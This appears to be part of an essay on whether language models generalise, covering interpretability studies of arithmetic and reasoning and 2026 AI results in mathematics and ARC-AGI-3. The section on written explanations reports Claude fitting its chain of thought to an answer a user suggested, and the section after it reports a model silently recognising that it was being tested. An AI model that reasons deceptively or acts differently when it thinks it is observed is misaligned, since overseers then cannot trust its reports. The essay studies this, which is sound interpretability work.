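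These accounts agree more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 corresponds to one point on the ten-mark circle, and one that responds to results from 150 to 180 corresponds to a stretch of a longer scale. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's important neurons rises and falls with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Claude similarly uses one path for the result's rough size and another for its last digit.

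Researchers disagree about whether one method organises the parts of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that would settle this. That step could be a trigonometric identity or a great many partial rules.

### Can a collection of heuristics be a procedure?

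Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. Even if every rule a model uses is partial, the rules can together form a procedure for addition. Column addition relies on a hundred memorised facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15, that each cover one case. They form a procedure because they cover every pair of digits and carrying connects the columns. Claude's two paths, one for a rough estimate and one for the last digit, could also form a complete method. If the estimate is always within 4 of the true sum, the nearest number with the right last digit is always the answer.

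A set of rules that gave the right answer for every pair of numbers below 100 would be a procedure for adding those numbers, even if the rules were untidy. Llama 3.1 8B comes close, getting 98 percent of these sums right, while GPT-J gets 80.5 percent right. But Llama 3 reads numbers up to about 1,000 as single tokens and splits longer ones into pieces, so a rule for single-token numbers does not help with a forty-digit sum.

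Within the tested range, Llama's rules were unreliable rather than missing. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. If gaps between the rules had caused the errors, fewer rules should have applied to the problems it got wrong, but on average more neurons had rules that applied to them. Those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Some rules fail to respond to cases they should cover, or respond too weakly.

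A model with limited internal rules can also follow a more general method by writing out its working. For column addition, the internal rules only have to add single digits reliably, because the written working records the columns and the carried digits. A model whose internal rules only work for numbers up to 1,000 could therefore still have a procedure for adding much longer numbers if it can use a chain of thought.

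### Mechanisms that work on any content

Some mechanisms are general even when the model doesn't write out its working. The best-known is the induction head. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes it as part of a circuit that checks whether the current token has appeared before and predicts the token that followed it last time. The circuit can continue a repeated sequence of arbitrary tokens, even if that sequence wasn't in the training data.

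In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models patterns such as A-B-A, made from arbitrary tokens, and asked for the last item of a new example. By swapping activations, they identified three groups of attention heads that act in turn. The earliest heads convert each token into a symbol for its role in the pattern, the next ones predict the next role, and the last ones retrieve the token that fills that role.

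The middle step works on roles rather than particular words, much like the symbol manipulation that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks would need to think systematically. This is good evidence that models do more than match surface patterns. But the patterns tested were very simple, and the result doesn't show that models handle arithmetic or word problems the same way.

General and specific mechanisms can also contribute to a single answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the attribution graph. The model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then names the capital, but it also associates Dallas directly with Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with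 California ones, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". The direct association can't explain that answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

### What happens inside when a harmless edit changes the answer

Behavioural tests can show that a model fails when names or wording change, but not why. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) traced such failures inside the network. They edited 677 school maths problems by either changing the names or rewriting the numbers, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". A "flip" is a problem that the model solved before the edit but not after it. The table shows flips as a percentage of all pairs of original and edited problems, and how many of 60 flips per model they could reverse by swapping activations.

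| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, rewritten numbers | Flips, all edits | Reversed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 45.1 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 33.5 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 28.8 | 0 of 60 |

The flip rates can't be read as drops in accuracy, because they leave out problems that went from wrong to right and Han and colleagues don't give the models' original scores. The rates for rewritten numbers are surprisingly high, given that paraphrasing lowered the score of Phi-4-mini, another small model, by only 3 points in Golsefid's test. An automatic grader that rejected answers such as "18 dollars" would produce false flips, and Han and colleagues report no check for this.

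In the swapping experiment, Han and colleagues copied activations from the run on the original problem into the run on the edited one, one layer at a time, at the tokens where the two runs diverged. In Llama, changing a single layer was usually enough to restore the right answer, so they conclude that its failures pass through a narrow pathway. In Mistral and Qwen, the failures seem to be spread over many layers. Disabling attention reversed slightly more of Mistral's flips than disabling MLP layers did, and the opposite was true of Qwen.

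A restored answer doesn't prove that Llama could have solved the edited problem. The swapped activations come from a run that ended in the right answer, so they may already contain part of that answer. A harder test is to apply one fixed correction to every problem. This repaired 12.2 percent of Llama's flips, 7.2 percent of Qwen's and 5.2 percent of Mistral's. The order fits the theory that Llama's failures are the most localised, although the gap between Llama and Qwen is under two standard errors. The three models are similar in size and failed on the same edits, but apparently for different internal reasons, so a single cause such as surface matching may not explain all brittleness.

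### Why the written explanation is not enough

A model's explanation of how it got an answer can be wrong, so asking for one is no substitute for tracing the computation, although it is much easier. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The attribution graph showed that it had instead used one path to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. The model had learned to add and had separately learned, from text written by people, how to describe addition.

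Unlike that explanation, a chain of thought comes before the answer and can be part of the computation, but it can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, which it can't do on its own, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a cosine that would fit. In an easier problem with a square root, the written steps did match the computation.

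A correct-looking chain of thought does not prove that the model followed the steps in it. One can test a written step by changing it and checking whether the answer changes to match. This test can't reveal steps that the model never writes down, and these are becoming more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

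One way to find steps that a model does not write out is to translate its activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without writing this in its output. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the team checked its main findings with other methods.

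### How much researchers can trace

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among the successes. Even those graphs leave out most of what the model does. The replacement model reproduces the original's activations imperfectly, and the method takes the attention patterns as given. The Dallas example is therefore good evidence that Claude can take an intermediate step, but we can't estimate from it how often Claude does so.

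A finding about one model may not hold for another. Trott compared small models that differed only in size or in their random starting parameters, looking for attention heads that focus on the previous token. These heads appeared at about the same point in training in every model, but their location varied. Researchers can therefore expect some simple mechanisms to recur, but have to locate them again in each new model.

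The two best-known teams in this field have scaled back their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who led the work on addition modulo 113, and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months.

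In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neural networks are far easier to understand than most researchers had believed. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of the units examined had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but thinks some of the reaction was overblown. Researchers could know what each unit does without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, labelled 91 percent of the important arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B, but researchers still disagree about whether models like it add by a single method.

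## Testing on problems that nobody had solved

A tester can rule out copying without access to a model's training data or activations by choosing a problem that nobody had solved when training ended. The tester records everything the model receives, then checks its answer. In mathematics, the best check is a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

Even then, someone may have solved an equivalent problem in another field, so a literature search is necessary. Anthropic says that when Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, it downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had found it earlier. The techniques behind a solution may also be in the training data, just as they are in the textbooks that mathematicians read.

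A new result can come from any mixture of four sources.

- **Stored techniques.** The model applies or combines methods from its training data.
- **Search.** The model tries many possibilities, and an automatic checker identifies the ones that work.
- **Human guidance.** A person suggests an approach or picks out the promising attempts.
- **A new idea.** The model introduces a concept or construction that earlier work lacked.

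Search can't do much unless the model's guesses are already good. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, with ten plausible options at each step and only one that works. A blind search would have 10¹⁰⁰ paths to try. A model that picks the right option 90 percent of the time will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9¹⁰⁰). A large team of AI agents could make that many attempts, and a checker could pick out the ones that succeed.

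### Record-breaking elliptic curves

The clearest example of combining a known technique with search involves elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. A curve's rank is the number of independent families of points on it whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit, so mathematicians look for curves with record-high ranks.

Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. He and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024, according to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024). They started from a surface made up of a family of elliptic curves, which generally have 17 independent points. They used a sieve to pick out promising curves, then searched those by computer for more points and found another 12 on the record curve.

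In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reproduces the fairly simple prompt for the first, which defines rank, asks for a curve with 30 independent points, and explains how to submit them in a file. A computer can easily check the answer. By November the record had reached 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) traces the searches to the technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Claude can't have copied the curves, because nobody had found them before, but it didn't need a new method to find them.

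### An algorithm that no experiment could have found

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the exponential time hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

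OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than n, and includes a Lean proof. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

A model that followed the prevailing view in its training text would probably have supported the hypothesis. Hundreds of studies relied on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), though Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it.

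The model also can't have found the algorithm by writing programs and timing them. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates how large a problem must be before an improved version of the algorithm would be faster than the best earlier ones. For general 3-SAT, the estimate is about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables, whereas the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. No computer could ever show that the algorithm is faster, so the model had to reason about how the number of steps grows with the number of variables.

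It is harder to say whether the algorithm contains a new idea. The same paper describes it as part of a broader model of computation that includes some existing techniques as special cases, so it could be either an extension of known methods or a new idea that also covers them. According to a label on Anthropic's paper, humans understand only "some parts" of it. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking.

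### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

Earlier that month, OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It later withdrew three of the manuscripts. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of three hours' worth of computation per solution. The prompt included an instruction to resolve the problem fully even if it was "open".

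Single prompts leave little room for human guidance, although people had already stated each problem precisely. The success rate was about 9 percent. The roughly 3,600 failures don't weaken the evidence from the successes, because nobody guesses a correct proof of a hard theorem, whereas a low score on a multiple-choice test might come from guessing.

The problems that the model failed to solve matter for judging what kind of ability it has. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed which problems these were, and that it published the agents' reasoning for only ten of those they solved. If most of the unsolved problems needed a new concept, the model would appear to have mastered existing techniques. That description would be less convincing if the failures were scattered at random.

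### Shared and disputed credit

In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with a Lean proof of 17 million lines. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is therefore excellent evidence of what the two could do together, but weaker evidence that Claude would have chosen the same approach alone. The proof's length doesn't show how deep it is, since a version with 76,000 lines appeared five days later.

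People can also contribute very little. For Claude's other result about the zeta function, the person working with it mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks this helped Claude overcome its initial doubts that it could make progress, but the encouragement contained no mathematics.

One could measure how much Alpöge's guidance contributed by giving the problem to another copy of the same model without help. The model's training has to have ended before the proof appeared, because the problem no longer tests novelty if the model could have seen the solution.

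Credit for the Navier–Stokes problem is in dispute. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours, according to To Pontiki's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη βρίσκει λύσεις που οι μαθηματικοί αναζητούσαν επί αιώνες* (2026).

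The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) gives both accounts.

If Buckmaster is right, the agents completed a plan that someone else had devised. That would still take great skill, but it would be much weaker evidence of a new idea, and a search of public text would never reveal the plan's source. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it turned its model on the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include this one, after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. OpenAI could infer from that news that a large search was worthwhile,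 even if it learned nothing about the method.

### Looking for new ideas

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. We would expect a higher share from AI if it mostly succeeded by trying candidates against a checker, because a computer can often test a proposed counterexample quickly.

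This is decent evidence against the view that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, but it doesn't distinguish search from insight. A model can also search for proofs, using Lean to check them, and some counterexamples require a new construction. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the accepted conjecture with an infinite family of arrangements (Alberto, 2026, *The Month AI Conquered Math*), a result that trying arrangements one at a time could never establish.

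A better sign of a new idea is that other people can use it. Within a week, human researchers had adapted the core technique of that proof to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). They would have had little to adapt if the model had just found a lucky arrangement.

A short proof of an old problem can also be a sign that a model generalises. Hugo Hadwiger conjectured in 1957 that eight smaller copies of a solid can always cover it if it has no dents or holes. Equivalently, eight distant lamps can always light its whole surface. A cube needs all eight, one for each corner. By 2023 mathematicians had proved only that 14 copies are always enough.

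*Gemini 4 Carbon de Google resolvió un problema matemático de 70 años* (Infobae, 2026) reports that an experimental system built on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the missing argument. Two lamps on opposite sides light everything except a thin, irregular band around the middle, called the shadow boundary. The system found a way to divide this band into six short pieces that each need one more lamp. Human experts then simplified the proof to about six pages of elementary geometry. The proof uses only old ideas, but nobody had combined them in almost 70 years. Geometers already knew about shadow boundaries, so the new part is probably the division into six.

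### Puzzles with invented rules

A tester can also make up new problems instead of using unsolved ones from mathematics. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that each one requires a rule the solver hasn't seen before. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games with no instructions or stated goal.

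One of these games, cd82, has a container, some paint and a target picture in the top left corner. One action rotates the container and another pours the paint. To reproduce the picture, the player has to discover that the container's angle determines where the paint goes, then line the container up and dip it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the rotation by its fourth step and the pouring by its sixth, but never identified how the two worked together. GPT-5.5 misidentified another game, about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout, a very clear case of surface matching.

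A level's score depends on how many actions the model takes, a, compared with a human playing for the first time, h:

score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.

Models are compared with the second-best of ten human players. A model that needs ten times as many actions as that player gets 1 percent for the level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, so trying everything is a poor strategy. Later levels count for more.

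GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90 percent on the first two versions of ARC-AGI in July 2026 but only 7.8 percent on the third. The scoring formula doesn't imply that it solved fewer than one game in ten, as Alberto concludes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, because a model that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the human would also get 7.8 percent. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose quickly. The table shows them as percentages, with and without an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

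| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 0.26 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2 | – |

The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that the best entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent a year earlier.

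The gap between the columns is largely due to the test setup rather than a lack of ability in the models. By July, no leading model had got past the first level of the game cd82 on the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it was allowed to retain its reasoning and condense long histories. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games.

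Other additions do supply information. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one familiar game with software that people had designed for it, and zero on an unfamiliar game. Chollet argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need such help, because ordinary people don't.

### What heavy search shows

Chollet distinguishes fluid intelligence, the ability to handle something new, from crystallised intelligence, meaning knowledge and practised skills. High scores on a familiar kind of task may reflect only practice, which a developer can provide with more data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, therefore asks how efficiently a system acquires a new skill.

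Search complicates this, because a program can generate possible rules for a grid puzzle and keep those that reproduce the example pairs. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system that does this with no neural network. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. But people had written the pattern-matchers that guided its search, so part of its skill came from them. A correct answer from any system that searches shows that it can find and apply an unfamiliar rule, but not that it finds rules as efficiently as a person does.

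ARC-AGI-3 counts every action against a model's score, but not its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. So it wasn't finding the rules by trying actions blindly in the games, though it may have tested many hypotheses in its reasoning. A full run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

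Astra's method is more revealing than its score. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, then used its own shorthand to keep track of the state and plan moves. Two months earlier, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had raised older models' scores with software that made them follow a similar method. The models had to write each game's rules as a program, test it against past moves, and use it to plan. (The 99 percent is slightly inflated, because the researchers reran weak games with a stronger model and kept the higher score.) Writing down rules, testing them and planning with them is a general procedure for unfamiliar games, and Astra seems to have adopted much of it without software that required it.

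### General relativity from 1911

In both open problems and ARC puzzles, someone else has set the task. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports a harder test proposed by Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He suggests training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

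Many of the ingredients existed by then. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. The mathematics of curved spaces was over 50 years old. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for this, with an extra turn per orbit of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)).

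Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds per century, since Mercury completes 415 orbits in that time.

Mercury would make a bad test question, though. The German schoolteacher Paul Gerber published the same formula in 1898 with a faulty derivation, so a model could repeat it without having the theory. The bending of starlight by the sun is a better question. General relativity predicts 1.75 arcseconds at the sun's edge, Einstein's 1911 calculation gave about half that, and nobody measured the bending until 1919.

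The test would be hard to run well. Later editions and misdated scans could leak the answer, and so could a prompt that asks for "a theory in which matter curves spacetime", since that gives away the main idea. A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so the model might be too weak. Testers should first check that it can solve the ordinary physics problems of that period.

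The test is attractive because nobody gives the model a precise conjecture. It has to work out that gravity needs a new theory and what form the theory should take. The ARC Prize organisers have a similar aim for ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027. They think the mathematics of 2026 showed AI working exhaustively through problems once people had formalised them, and they want the new version to test whether AI can create new ideas.

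### Does novelty refute interpolation?

The results of 2026 refute the claim that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data. They also rule out narrow surface matching as an explanation of these successes, because there was no usual answer to give, and for 3-SAT the usual assumption was wrong.

Many of the results probably blend known techniques, as a sceptic might say, and the elliptic curves certainly fit that description. But if blending known techniques counts as interpolation, so does almost any correct answer, including general relativity. It is more useful to ask which source was responsible for each result, and to answer that we need the prompts, the failed attempts and the reasoning.

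The results also don't show how reliable a model is elsewhere. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the Riemann proof by pointing out that AI still can't drive a car in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. Driving requires vision and control, so this is weak evidence about language models in particular. A closer example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, before anyone found the settings that let it finish a simple painting game. Earlier in 2026, leading models were still telling people who wanted to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

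A model can be this uneven because a theorem needs only one correct proof, which a checker can pick out of thousands of failed attempts, whereas a procedure has to give the right answer across a whole class of problems. The 3-SAT algorithm is itself a procedure, since it works on every 3-SAT formula, but the process that discovered it may be less general. To estimate how general that process is, researchers would need to know which problems a model failed as well as which it solved. OpenAI could start by publishing the results for the other 3,600.
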